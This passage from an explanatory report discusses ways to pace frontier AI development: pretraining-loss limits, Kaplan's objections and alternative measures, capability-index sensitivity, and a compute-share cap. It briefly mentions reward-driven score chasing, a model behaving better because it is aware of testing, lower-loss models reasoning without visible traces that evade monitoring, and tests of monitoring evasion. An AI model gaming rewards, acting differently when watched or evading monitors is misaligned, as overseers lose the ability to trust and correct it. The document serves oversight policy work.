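Thresholds on a level are also less sensitive to error than thresholds on a rate. An error of 3.3 points in one score moves a forecast date by about six weeks at the recent pace. Using a rate requires estimating two slopes and deciding where one ends, and in METR's case reasonable estimates ranged from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. A policy that uses a rate could limit this problem by acting on the upper end of the interval, so that uncertainty leads to more caution instead of delay.

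### Kaplan's alternative to a limit on loss

The dispute over measures took on practical importance in November 2026, when Pachocki suggested using limits on pretraining loss to slow AI development. Each company would adopt the same limits and promise not to cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss is useful for this purpose because it summarizes broad ability in one number, does not saturate as benchmarks do, and is available before reinforcement learning begins.

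Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit. The first is that it misses gains from reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives the figures he used.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on AECI. At AECI's earlier rate of increase, 12 points is nearly ten months of progress.

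Kaplan also worries that companies could make loss look worse with almost no downside, for example by changing how a training run ends or by using a different training objective. Customers don't choose a model for its low loss, but to lower its score on an index like the ECI, a company would have to weaken its product or lie about it. This argument is strong for an index built from public benchmarks that outsiders can run, and weaker for one built mostly from private benchmarks.

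He also fears that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards smaller base models with more intense reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, the score for misaligned behaviour fell as the base model grew, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most aware of being tested and may have behaved better for that reason. More pretraining also carries a risk, because OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

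Companies would also have to agree on a common text and method for measuring loss before they could share a numerical limit. Their current figures are clearly on different scales. GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761 and Fable 5.2 a loss of 0.237, although their AECI scores are only three points apart.

Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding three other measures: capability after all training is complete, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, including how involved people remain. Independent evaluators with employee-level access would test unreleased models. He also supports a waiting period of some days before a company uses a new internal model for capabilities research.

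Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would delay its next frontier pretraining run by at least six weeks. A six-week pause is too short to verify with an index. Even if all progress stopped for that long, AECI would be only about 3.3 points lower than if the recent pace had continued, which is roughly the uncertainty in a single ECI score.

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, responds that the share of development work done by AI and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as performance. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports on both, covering how much research AI performs and how well people oversee the company's agents. It also reports how the company divides its computing power.

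*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a cap that auditors could enforce without a capability index or any model's score. The cap would limit the share of a company's computing that goes to capabilities research. Companies would disclose how they use their computing, and independent auditors would check the figures. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They consider this insufficient on its own and would use the time to set up a more durable policy. The one-year estimate still depends on a forecast of how quickly AI would improve with less computing.
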